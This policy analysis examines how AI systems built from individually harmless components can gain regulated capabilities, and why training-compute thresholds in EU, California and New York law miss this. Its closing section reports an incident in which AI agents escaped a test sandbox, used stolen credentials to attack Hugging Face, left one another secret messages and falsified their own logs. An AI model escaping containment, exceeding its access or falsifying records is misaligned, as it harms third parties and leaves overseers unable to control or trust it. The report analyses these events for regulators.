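# Regulating AI capability that emerges only when harmless components are combined

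## Components, systems and what a legal definition has to do

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence mostly attach duties to one thing at a time, usually a model. The duties begin once the computing power used to train the model, or its capability in tests, passes a limit. But people seldom use a model by itself. They combine it with other software, and sometimes with other models, and the resulting system can do things that none of its parts can do alone, so a rule written for the parts may not cover the combined system. Legislators have faced this problem before, with chemicals that are dangerous only when mixed and with weapons that cross a border as spare parts. How well their earlier solutions fit AI depends first on what the parts are.

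### The parts of a coding agent

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a fault in a shop's checkout page. The agent is built around a model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model of the current kind as trained parameters, which are the numbers that training has adjusted, plus their architecture, which is the specification for computing with them. A language model in this sense takes in text and puts out text, so it cannot open the file that contains the fault.

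To edit files and run tests, a model needs tools, meaning software or equipment that it can call. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, sketches a bare-bones agent with four tools: one each for running commands, reading files, writing files, and searching and replacing text in files. The software that connects the model to its tools is called the scaffold. If a programmer wants to change an online shop's checkout code, the scaffold sends the model the request and a list of the tools. The model responds with a call, such as one to read the checkout file, and the scaffold reads the file and returns its contents. When the model proposes an edit, the scaffold applies it, runs the shop's tests and returns any error message. This cycle repeats until the tests pass or the scaffold reaches a preset limit.

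That description contains the four elements that de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, says a harness must have: a loop, an interface to tools, a way of choosing which text the model receives at each step, and some control that does not depend on the model following instructions. "Harness" is the engineers' newer word for this layer. Some writers use "scaffold" for what someone assembles before the run and "harness" for the program that executes it, but *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out that the scaffold's contents keep changing during the run, so the two do not stay separate.

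An AI system consists of a model, its tools and its scaffold. Sun and colleagues' definition requires one or more models, an interface to some environment, and the configuration that connects them. Under Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act, too, a model becomes a system only when further components, such as a user interface, are added. Some components are harder to classify. On Sun and colleagues' test, a small trained add-on that adjusts a model is part of the model, but the standing instructions a company gives it and a database it searches are not. A filter that screens the model's outputs may or may not be part of the model, depending on whether the filter was trained. Companies have also changed the labels they use. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" for GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7.

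Training compute is the total number of operations a developer uses to train a model before release. Engineers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic). Inference compute is what the finished model uses when it runs, and whoever runs it decides how much to use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that extra inference compute lets a system solve harder problems. Other additions make up for particular weaknesses. In the scheme described in *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026), a search index supplies knowledge from after the model's training, a code interpreter does exact calculation, repeated sampling gives several answers to choose from, and a checker sends bad answers back. A programmer can add a scaffold, ten tools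 and a thousand retries to a model without changing its training compute.

### The gap that component tests leave

Let S be a set of components and c(S) the share of attempts at some dangerous task in which S succeeds, with a fixed budget of inference compute and competent testers. Let T be the legal limit. A rule that tests components one by one applies only if some single component reaches T. It misses every set for which

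max c({i}) < T < c(S),

where i runs over the components in S.

In a hypothetical example, T is 50%. A general-purpose model scores 5% alone, a specialised scientific model scores 8%, and a code interpreter scores 0% because it does nothing until something calls it. Together they score 60%. Each component passes its test by scoring well below T, but the combined system exceeds it. Adding up the separate scores would not reveal this, because they total only 13%.

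A system can be more capable than its components even when it contains only one model. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of independent attempts, a scaffold runs it repeatedly, and a tool detects a success when one occurs. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which passes 50% at the fourteenth attempt. Real attempts are not independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so fourteen is an underestimate, but repetition still raises the chance of success.

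Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a simplified version of the point, in which a system either has a capability or lacks it. Suppose any system with harmless capabilities A and B also gains forbidden capability C. A system is then safe with either A or B alone but unsafe with both. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) traces the failure to the word "and" in such rules. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new, and security engineers have studied for decades how intruders combine minor permissions into major ones. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, had also found by experiment that testing models one at a time is inadequate. Spera adds some evidence that "and" dependencies are common, since they appeared in 42.6% of 900 recorded multi-tool runs from two public benchmarks. Those runs were of ordinary tasks,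 so the figure measures how often tools depend on one another, not how often the result is dangerous.

A regulator would struggle to test every combination, because the number grows so quickly. Three components make only four sets of two or more, but twenty make 1,048,555, even before anyone varies the settings. Gravara and colleagues report that designers face the same combinatorial growth. Checking one particular set is much easier. If the rules for how components combine are written down, one can tell whether a set is a minimal dangerous one by checking it once and then again with each member removed, and each check is fast. Spera claims that even this decision is computationally intractable, but that appears to be mistaken. In practice, though, nobody has the rules written down, and the list of dangerous sets can be enormous.

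In Spera's model, adding components never removes a capability, so any part of a safe system is also safe. This assumption fails for real systems, which may include components meant to lower c(S), such as output filters. A system that scores 20% with its filter might score 60% after someone removes the filter. Testing only the finished system therefore misses capabilities that appear when a component is removed.

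All of this shows that a gap can exist, but not how large it is. *Harness Engineering* conjectures that a simple scaffold on a leading model would match a well-known minimal agent on a standard test of software repair, and that further gains would depend mainly on the model. If that held for dangerous tasks, testing each model with a plain scaffold would close much of the gap. The evidence is hard to interpret because, according to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), earlier comparisons of agents ran different scaffolds on different models and could not separate the two effects.

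### Two ways for a definition to fail

A legal definition can be under-inclusive, leaving out dangerous combinations, or over-inclusive, covering harmless software. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) finds both faults in training-compute thresholds, which may miss a misinformation bot that needs little compute and catch a climate model that needs a lot.

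Fixing one fault tends to worsen the other. In the invented example, a legislator who wants to keep component tests could cut T from 50% to 8%. The rule would then cover the scientific model, but also every other model that scores 8%, most of which nobody will ever combine with anything harmful. It would still miss the code interpreter, which scores 0%. Alternatively, the law could cover combinations directly, with words such as "software that lets a model call tools in a loop". That wording would include the dangerous combination, but also the agent that repaired the checkout page and the bare-bones agent in *Harness Engineering*, which is about 90 lines of Python.

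A narrower definition invites people to design around it. If a statute copied De Macedo's four conditions, a developer could escape regulation by deleting the safeguards, because a scaffold with no limits and no checks fails the fourth condition. The conditions are precise and sort real products consistently, but De Macedo wrote them for engineers and proposes no such statute. Wang and colleagues describe a real case from farming. EU law on genetically modified organisms targeted crops altered by recombinant DNA technology, and seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that induce random mutations, with risks that may be as great or greater.

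Wang and colleagues conclude that regulators should generally target uses and consequences, and should use technical measures only where rules about use are impractical, the technology itself poses a severe and plausible risk, and the benefits outweigh the harms. The dangerous combinations that most worry legislators are likely to meet all three conditions, and a rule that takes effect only after the use has occurred comes too late to prevent a catastrophic harm.

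Officials must also be able to apply the definition. Sun and colleagues say that a non-specialist should be able to apply it from the text alone, that each element should correspond to something observable or documented, and that it should exclude anything that would make enforcement disproportionate. They add that the boundary between model and system matters only to the extent that it reflects who controls what. Their example is Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition system on up to three billion images. When regulators objected on privacy grounds, the company argued that its algorithm and its database were separate components and that the algorithm was neutral. Any company that combines components could make the same argument. Clearview kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, which Sun and colleagues attribute mainly to differences in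 privacy law.

### Four facts to which a duty can attach

The trade-off between the two errors depends on which fact triggers the duty, and a better choice of fact can reduce both. Four kinds of fact could trigger it.

A legal duty can depend on an item's properties, such as its training compute, its test score or its presence on a list. AI law has relied on such properties because an official can check them before anyone has done harm and without asking what anyone intends. But joint capability is not a property of any single component, so lawmakers can regulate it this way only by treating a set of components as the item and specifying which sets the duty covers.

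A duty can instead attach to a person's purpose or knowledge. A seller would then be culpable for supplying a scaffold to a buyer they know is planning an attack, but not for selling the same scaffold to a shop. This approach would leave ordinary software almost entirely unaffected. However, it depends on somebody knowing about the harmful use, and Wang and colleagues observe that many eventual uses of a general-purpose model are hard or impossible for its developer to foresee.

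The law can also add up a quantity over several acts, such as purchases, accounts or runs, and apply the limit to the total. This addresses evasion by splitting one large act into many small ones. It works for quantities that can be added, such as FLOP, but capability scores cannot be, as the gap between 13% and 60% shows. The total is therefore at best a stand-in for what a combination can do.

Finally, a duty can attach to common control, so that everything one person or company directs counts as one system, however many separate components it has. Sun and colleagues come close to this when they say the key regulatory question is whether an artefact has "a distinct actor and a distinct locus of control". This approach doesn't work when no one directs the whole system.

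### Four cases

Four hypothetical cases place these facts in different hands.

1. A company runs many copies of its own model with tools.
2. A start-up joins two vendors' models with an open-source scaffold.
3. A person uses several services separately, and no provider sees the whole task.
4. A developer publishes a general-purpose scaffold that strangers join to openly released models.

In case 1, a single company holds every relevant fact. It knows the training compute, sets the inference budget, can log each run and can test the assembly as it operates. Products roughly like this are common. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, for example, are scaffolds from companies that also make the models. A law still has to settle whether a thousand copies working on one task count as one system or a thousand.

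In Case 2, the facts are spread across several parties. Each vendor can test its own model but may not know that the other's is involved, and the people who wrote the scaffold may never have heard of the start-up. Only the start-up can measure c(S), and it may have the least money and expertise to do so. Lawyers and engineers call such a company a downstream developer, meaning one that builds on models that others trained.

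Case 3 has no software scaffold. A person does that work by hand, choosing what each service receives, checking what comes back, and carrying the output to the next service. Under Sun and colleagues' definition, the services may be several AI systems rather than one larger system, because no configuration connects them. Each provider sees only a fragment of the task, which may look like homework. The person's purpose is the only fact that covers the whole task, and the person has a strong reason to hide it.

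In Case 4, one person writes and publishes the scaffold and others use it. The scaffold scores 0% when tested alone. De Macedo considers it an advantage that a scaffold requires no specific model, and this lets strangers attach a scaffold to any open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). The publisher does not know who these people are, which models they choose or what they want done, and cannot recall the code.

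## How much capability comes from combining components

The scores of 5%, 8% and 60% in the previous section are hypothetical. Researchers measure real gaps by running the same task with and without an added component, but the results are hard to compare because they come in different units. One tool adds ten points to a mathematics score, while another lets a model do something it could not attempt before. The earliest broad survey of these gains, from 2023, converted them into training compute, which many legal thresholds are based on.

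### Gains measured in training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) measure how much a tool or scaffold improves a trained model by estimating how much extra training would have produced the same improvement. They call this measure the compute-equivalent gain. They add the tool or scaffold to a model trained with compute C and record its new score on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems). They then estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the addition would need to reach that score. The gain is C′/C, so a gain of 5 means that the addition improved the score on that benchmark as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

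The first example is Toolformer, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters. Its developers fine-tuned it (gave it a short round of further training) to call a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. The original model took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, and the fine-tuning added roughly 0.1%. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, Toolformer beat GPT-3, which had no tools and took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, or 20.7 times as much as the original model. Because Toolformer did better than GPT-3, the estimate is a lower bound: the tools helped as much as increasing training compute more than 20-fold. On a different set of question-answering tests the lower bound was only 7, and on translation Toolformer showed no significant improvement, although it could call a translator.

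The factor of 20 probably overstates how much Toolformer's tools contributed. C′ should be the least compute that would reach the score, but GPT-3's developers did not train it that efficiently. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) describes how later research favoured smaller models trained on more data than had been usual. A model trained this way could probably have matched GPT-3 with less compute.

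The table gives estimates from Davidson and colleagues for five additions.

| Addition | How it works | Estimated gain | Inference compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | The model calls a calculator, search engine and other tools | From 1 (none) to more than 20 | Unchanged |
| Text retrieval | The system looks up similar passages while the model writes | 43 on one dataset, almost none on two others | Up to 1.1 times |
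| Chain of thought | The prompt tells the model to reason step by step | About 9 on several benchmarks | About 10 times |
| LATS | A scaffold explores many possible solutions, tests them and continues from the best | More than 10 on a coding benchmark | About 80 times |
| Verifier | A second model rates 100 solutions and submits the best | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 200 times |

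Most additions in the survey had a gain above 5, and the fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The survey also covers changes to the model itself, such as fine-tuning on cleaner data, so its overall figures do not describe combinations alone. Davidson and colleagues worked only from other people's published results, and they say they have little confidence in any single estimate but more in the general pattern.

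Some additions could not be given a value for C′, the training compute that would produce the same improvement. One 2023 agent connected copies of GPT-4 to a web search, a code interpreter and a liquid-handling robot, and it synthesised several chemicals. A model that only writes text cannot move liquids, however long its developers train it.

### Extra attempts and the need for a checker

Several of the larger gains in the table required a lot of inference compute. According to Ellis-Mohr and colleagues, experiments have repeatedly found that accuracy rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of inference compute, and their theory reproduces this pattern. If ten times the compute adds 8 points, for example, a hundred times adds 16 and a thousand times adds 24. A user with a large budget can therefore keep improving a fixed model's accuracy for some time, but the cost rises steeply.

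How much repeated attempts help depends on whether something can recognise a right answer. In the previous section's example, they helped only because a tool detected when one succeeded. The verifier in the table did the same for school-level mathematics problems. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that in many earlier uses of language models, checking an answer was about as hard as producing one, and that simple methods such as majority voting often gained too little to be worthwhile.

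Two achievements of autumn 2026, a factorisation and a formal proof, could be checked almost perfectly. Anyone can confirm the factorisation by multiplying two numbers, and a computer can confirm the proof line by line.

### The RSA factoring records

RSA is a widely used encryption method. Its security depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that someone multiplied to make a very large one. In 1991 the company behind it published a list of such products as a challenge. The largest that anyone had publicly factored by 2020 was RSA-250, a number of 250 digits, or 829 bits. That took several months and thousands of computers, according to Hall, in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*

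The record stood for six years. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI start-up Cognition posted a factor of RSA-260, which has 862 bits. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896, which has 896 bits, and announced the two primes in *RSA-896* (Weis 2026). Early reports disagreed about Lu's method. Hall wrote the day after Lu's post that Lu had seemingly not used AI, but noted conflicting posts from the account of Devin, Cognition's coding agent. A later report by kjfriedo, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, credits GPUs (the processors on which most AI runs) and AI agents.

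The RSA-896 system had three main parts. One was CADO-NFS, an existing open-source program for the general number field sieve, the standard method for factoring numbers of this size. The method looks for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the number being factored. For example, 10² and 3² both leave 9 when divided by 91, and the difference between 10 and 3 is 7, which is a factor of 91. Finding such a pair for a 270-digit number takes an enormous search, but much of it can be split among machines working at the same time.

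The other parts were Claude and a large stock of idle GPUs. *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), a Japanese account of Weis's post, describes how Claude helped adapt CADO-NFS to GPUs and then ran it as a low-priority job in the gaps between Anthropic's regular work. The job used up to 2,048 GPUs over ten days and about 30 GPU-years in total, or an average of about 1,100 GPUs.

None of these parts could have set the record alone. CADO-NFS was freely available during the time when nobody broke the record, the GPUs had no suitable program to run, and a language model cannot factor a 270-digit number by writing text. Each part's contribution is harder to determine. Claude did engineering work that skilled programmers might also have done. Emmanuel Thomé, who had helped to factor RSA-250, told Hall that RSA-260 was "certainly feasible" and would take about three times as much computation.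 Nobody gave the same GPUs to a team of experts without an agent, so the timing is the best evidence that the agents mattered. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* lists a third number, RSA-270, as factored in 2026 and attributes all three results to faster engineering.

The practical effect was limited. According to technews, Weis considers 1,024-bit RSA keys vulnerable to many organisations with data-centre fleets of GPUs. The 2,048-bit keys in common use remain safe. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that they are about 35 billion times harder to break than RSA-896.

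Running a conventional program used most of the 30 GPU-years, and that computation counts as neither training nor inference. A rule that added up training and inference compute would therefore have left out the largest input to the result.

### The computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995. Formalising the proof means rewriting it in a language that lets a computer check each step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reported in September that Claude had done this in 11 days, writing 13 million lines in the language Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

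*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) attributes the work to one researcher and dozens of agents, each a separate running copy of the model with its own tools. The agents wrote about 6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in total. Their early attempts failed because they lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The researchers then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform for formalising mathematics. It kept a shared graph linking each statement to the smaller statements it depended on, so agents could look up which pieces were ready for work. It also kept each proof in its own file, so agents did not overwrite one another's work.

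One project failed before switching to Prove2Me and succeeded afterwards, but this was not a controlled trial. Human mathematics was also a component. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician leading a separate effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, explains that the agents' proof followed an exposition published by three mathematicians in 1995.

In November, Martin and colleagues reported a second run, using an early version of the newer Claude Fable 5.2. Its 1,000 agents, one leading and 999 helping, worked without Prove2Me or a researcher to steer them. They had general-purpose tools: a command line, a file editor, Lean and its library of existing mathematics, the version-control program Git, and a shared database in which they claimed tasks and left notes. They finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times faster than the first team, used a third of the tokens, and produced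 a proof a seventh as long.

The newer model may have been able to organise the work that Prove2Me had organised for its predecessor, but several other things had also changed. The second team was many times larger, and it started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas (smaller results) already proved in the first run. It also still relied on software, with the database and Git doing part of the coordination that Prove2Me had done. Hardware also mattered. When the researchers put 100 agents on a single shared machine, they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

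The two runs also don't show whether a team can do more than a single agent or only finishes sooner. To find out, someone would have to run one agent for the same 2 billion tokens.

### Whether the strongest model sets the ceiling

Many engineers think that most of a system's capability comes from its best model. *Harness Engineering* made a similar conjecture about software repair, and there is good evidence for it. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* reports that Fable 5 at a lower "effort" setting, which uses less inference compute, often matched or beat earlier models at their highest settings. Digital Applied (2026) quotes results on FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, from Anthropic's own documentation. Fable 5 scored 29.3% on the harder problems, against 13.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.7% for GPT-5.5. On the broader set the scores were 46.3%, 34.3% and 25.5%, so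 Fable 5's relative lead was larger on the harder problems. Fable 5 at medium effort also beat every other model at any effort on this benchmark.

These comparisons cover only the range of effort that each developer offers, so they do not show what Opus 4.8 could do with a thousand attempts and a good checker. In the LATS result in the table, by contrast, GPT-3.5 inside that scaffold beat GPT-4, which had taken an estimated ten times as much compute to train. But GPT-4 had only a few solved examples in its prompt. Anyone who can put a scaffold around the weaker model can usually put it around the stronger one, and then the stronger one is likely to lead again.

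Scaffolds also help little when the model inside them is too weak. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 test of four agent designs on tasks related to autonomous replication, which would require a system to obtain money and run copies of itself. The agents could generally search files for a password, but none created a Bitcoin wallet. An addition often starts to work only once a model is large enough, so better models can make scaffolds more valuable for a time.

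Groups of smaller models have a mixed record. In three case studies on object detection, question answering and mathematics, Gravara and colleagues built systems from several components that came within 2.5 to 4 percentage points of single large models' accuracy and cut costs by up to 71%. This is useful to businesses, and it could matter to regulators if it let people approach a controlled capability with uncontrolled components. The results are not evidence that such groups exceed the best model, but the systems weren't designed to do that. In a sample of 100 school mathematics problems, a small model running on one ordinary GPU solved 78%, but the rest needed models costing up to a hundred times more per question.

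Over time, developers build some of these additions into the models. When Davidson and colleagues repeated their estimate for chain of thought using newer models, the gains were smaller. This absorption can be partial, as in the game-playing systems that Ellis-Mohr and colleagues discuss. AlphaGo used one network to propose moves and another to judge positions, and its successor AlphaGo Zero merged them into one. Yet AlphaGo Zero still played far better with a search program around it than without. Absorption helps a law that relies on testing models, because testers can begin to find a capability that once needed a scaffold by examining the next model alone, though people can use the combination before then.

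The factoring records also narrow the claim. A better language model would not have made 2,048-bit keys breakable, because the algorithm and the number of GPUs set the limit. The strongest model probably does set the limit when a model handles the hardest reasoning, but when it connects other powerful components, any of them can be the limit.

### From benchmarks to dangerous tasks

The best-supported finding is that tools let a model act on files, programs and equipment it could not otherwise reach. The evidence is nearly as strong that repeated attempts help with tasks whose results can be checked easily and reliably. Some cyberattacks fit this description, because an attacker usually learns within seconds whether an attempt to break into a computer has worked. The attacker can therefore use a thousand attempts much as the mathematicians' agents used Lean. Someone designing a biological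 weapon, however, would have to test each candidate in a laboratory, so running more copies of a model would mostly produce more untested designs. Large gains from combining components are therefore much more plausible for cyberattacks than for biology, where they remain largely conjecture.

Jones and colleagues also showed that people can misuse models in combination even when each one is safe by itself.

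Much less is known about how gains accumulate. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of more than 67 on mathematics benchmarks for a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific text. When the system also took a majority vote among many answers, their estimate for two such benchmarks rose above 2,000. But two additions can also correct the same weakness, so that the second adds little, and Davidson and colleagues leave the total effect of combining many additions as an open question. A regulator therefore cannot predict the combined effect of ten tools by multiplying their individual gains.

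## Training-compute thresholds and what they count

Because it is hard to predict what a combined system can do, most laws on advanced AI rely on each model's training compute. The European Union set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and California set its threshold at 10²⁶. To apply either threshold, officials must decide which operations to count and, when several companies have worked on a model, which company to attribute them to.

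### The EU's cumulative total

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". These developers must test for large-scale dangers and reduce them, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a model belongs to this class once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, though it may argue that its model is an exception.

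In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines with two methods of estimating the total. One multiplies the number of chips by their running time and the speed they actually achieve. The other works from the model's size. Training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text: two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about

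6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is just over the line.

Recital 111 of the Act lists pre-training (the long first stage, on general data), fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (text that a model writes for training) as examples of what "cumulative" includes. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a small model and another 4 × 10²⁴ to run a large model that writes part of the training text. The training alone falls below the threshold, but the total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ exceeds it. The recital does not mention the computation used to train the large model, which may have been many times greater.

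Engineers can also merge two models into one by averaging their parameters. On the natural reading of "cumulative", the merged model's total includes the computation used to train both originals. If the engineers instead keep the two models separate and let them exchange messages, there is no single model to which that total could be assigned.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP, using criteria in Annex XIII that include the model's autonomy and its access to tools. This lets officials consider what surrounds a model, but they must still choose one model to designate, and a system made of five modest models has no obvious candidate.

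### California's line and the laws that followed

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose foundation model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A frontier developer is a person who trains such a model and uses, or intends to use, at least that much computing power on it. A large frontier developer is one whose annual revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The California Department of Technology must review these definitions every year.

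Large developers have heavier duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer that meets only the compute test must publish a high-level transparency report, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state.

Counting reinforcement learning towards the threshold closes an important loophole. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Those attempts use the same kind of computation that customers later buy. A thousand attempts count towards the 10²⁶ threshold if a developer runs them to train the model, but not if a customer runs them after release.

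SB 53's definition does not mention synthetic data or distillation (training a smaller model to reproduce a larger one's outputs). New York's legislature tried to address distillation in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. That version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, and any model distilled from one of them with more than $5 million of computing. Without the distillation provision, a company could train one very large model, keep it in-house and release only cheaper models distilled from it, which the Act would not cover. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December, subject to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

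Illinois has since enacted SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states as having legislated on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the New York and Illinois laws as inspired by SB 53, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that their requirements are stronger than California's. Even so, the stronger requirements do not address a combination in which no model meets the definition.

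In January 2025 the US Commerce Department applied the same threshold to exports. Its rule controlled the export of a model's weights (its trained parameters) if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted weights that a developer had openly published. The Trump administration announced that May that it was withdrawing the rule, days before most of the requirements were due to apply. If the rule had survived, a company would have needed permission to export one model above the threshold, but not to export several models below it that the buyer planned to run together.

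### Three sums

Suppose a company called Alder trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the 10²⁶ threshold in California's SB 53. Six months later, Alder uses another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to improve the model with reinforcement learning. SB 53 counts both amounts, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the improved model is a frontier model and Alder is a frontier developer. The counting rule works as intended here, since Alder cannot avoid the law by training in stages.

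Now suppose Alder stops at 9 × 10²⁵ and licenses the model to an unrelated company, Birch, which does the extra 2 × 10²⁵ of training itself. The definition of a frontier model includes "the original training run" without limiting it to one company's work. On the most natural reading, Birch is "the developer", Alder's model is the "preceding foundation model", and the new model is a frontier model because its total is again 1.1 × 10²⁶.

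But to be a frontier developer, a person must have used, or intend to use, enough computing power on the model to reach the threshold. Alder used 9 × 10²⁵ and Birch used 2 × 10²⁵, so neither qualifies. The model is therefore a frontier model with no frontier developer, and since the law's duties fall on developers, they apply to no one.

A regulator could reply that Birch "used" Alder's computation by starting from Alder's model. This argument has some support, because the threshold Birch must reach is defined by a total that includes Alder's original training run. But it stretches the meaning of "used", since Alder had finished that run before Birch began. A court deciding whether to impose a penalty would probably prefer the narrower reading.

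An earlier California bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a separate rule for anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model. Even that rule would have missed Birch, because Alder's model was below the threshold and so was not a covered model.

There may be a similar gap within a single corporate group. SB 53 adds together the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, but it has no equivalent rule for their computation. A group could try to stay below the compute threshold by giving each stage of training to a different subsidiary. A court might well count the stages together anyway, but it could also infer from the revenue rule that the drafters would have written one for computation if they had wanted it.

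Suppose a company runs five different models together, each trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Their combined training compute is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 50% above California's threshold, but SB 53 covers none of them. The EU's lower threshold covers each model individually, but it would not cover five models trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, although these total 4.5 × 10²⁵.

| Example | California, 10²⁶ | EU, 10²⁵ |
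|---|---|---|
| Alder trains with 9 × 10²⁵, then adds 2 × 10²⁵ | Alder has duties | Alder has duties from the start |
| Alder trains with 9 × 10²⁵, Birch adds 2 × 10²⁵ | Probably nobody has duties | Alder has duties for the original model |
| One company runs five models of 3 × 10²⁵ | No duties | Duties for each model separately |
| One company runs five models of 9 × 10²⁴ | No duties | No duties, unless the Commission designates a model |

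Birch does not also take on duties in the EU, because the separate rule for modifiers applies only to those who use more than a third of the original training compute, and Birch used 22%.

A law that simply added up the training compute of every model in a system could overstate what the system can do. Five models trained on much the same text have learned much the same things, and together they are unlikely to match one model trained with five times the compute of each. Such a law would also burden a bank that uses five models for five unrelated jobs.

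Tools can have a larger effect than extra models. Most of the additions that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a compute-equivalent gain above 5. With a gain of 5, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ on the benchmark used to measure the gain. None of the laws adjusts its compute total for this.

### Why adding inference compute would not be enough

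The obvious repair is to count inference compute as well, but on the same scale the amounts are too small. Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. The first team of agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem wrote about 6 billion tokens. Anthropic has not published the model's size, so assume for illustration that it used 100 billion parameters at a time. Writing the proof then took

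2 × 10¹¹ × (6 × 10⁹) = 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP,

or about one part in 80,000 of California's limit. The agents also had to read files and one another's notes. If they read a hundred times as much as they wrote, the total would still be close to a thousandth of the limit. Adding it to the model's training compute would hardly ever change which side of the line the model was on.

A rule that added up all inference compute would cover a popular chatbot long before it covered a team of agents working for 11 days on one hard task. A chatbot of the same assumed size that processed 10¹⁵ tokens in a year would use 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, perhaps mostly on everyday requests such as homework help and recipes.

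A useful limit on inference would therefore have to be much lower and apply to a single task or project. Someone would then have to decide where one task ends and the next begins. The boundary is clearer for training, because a training run ends in an identifiable product.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 several of OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an intruder had used a malicious dataset to run code on its systems and had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Days later OpenAI reported that its own models were responsible. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI attributed the attack to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it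 had not yet released. Bloomberg reported that three models were involved, while The Next Web later referred to two.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software libraries. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, gained wider permissions and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. Their recorded reasoning was that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and they broke in partly by using stolen credentials. Nobody had instructed them to target the company, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

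OpenAI later gave two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, limited access to investigate. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the groups found that agents inside OpenAI's systems had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

This was a real instance of case 1 from the opening section, in which one company runs many copies of its own models with tools. It is weaker evidence about joint capability, because the unreleased model might have managed the break-in alone, and the published accounts do not describe a comparison run with one model or one agent. The accounts do show that hundreds of agents can divide up an attack without human direction. SB 53's compute test does not measure this, because running 700 copies of a model adds no training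 compute.

### Why California required no report

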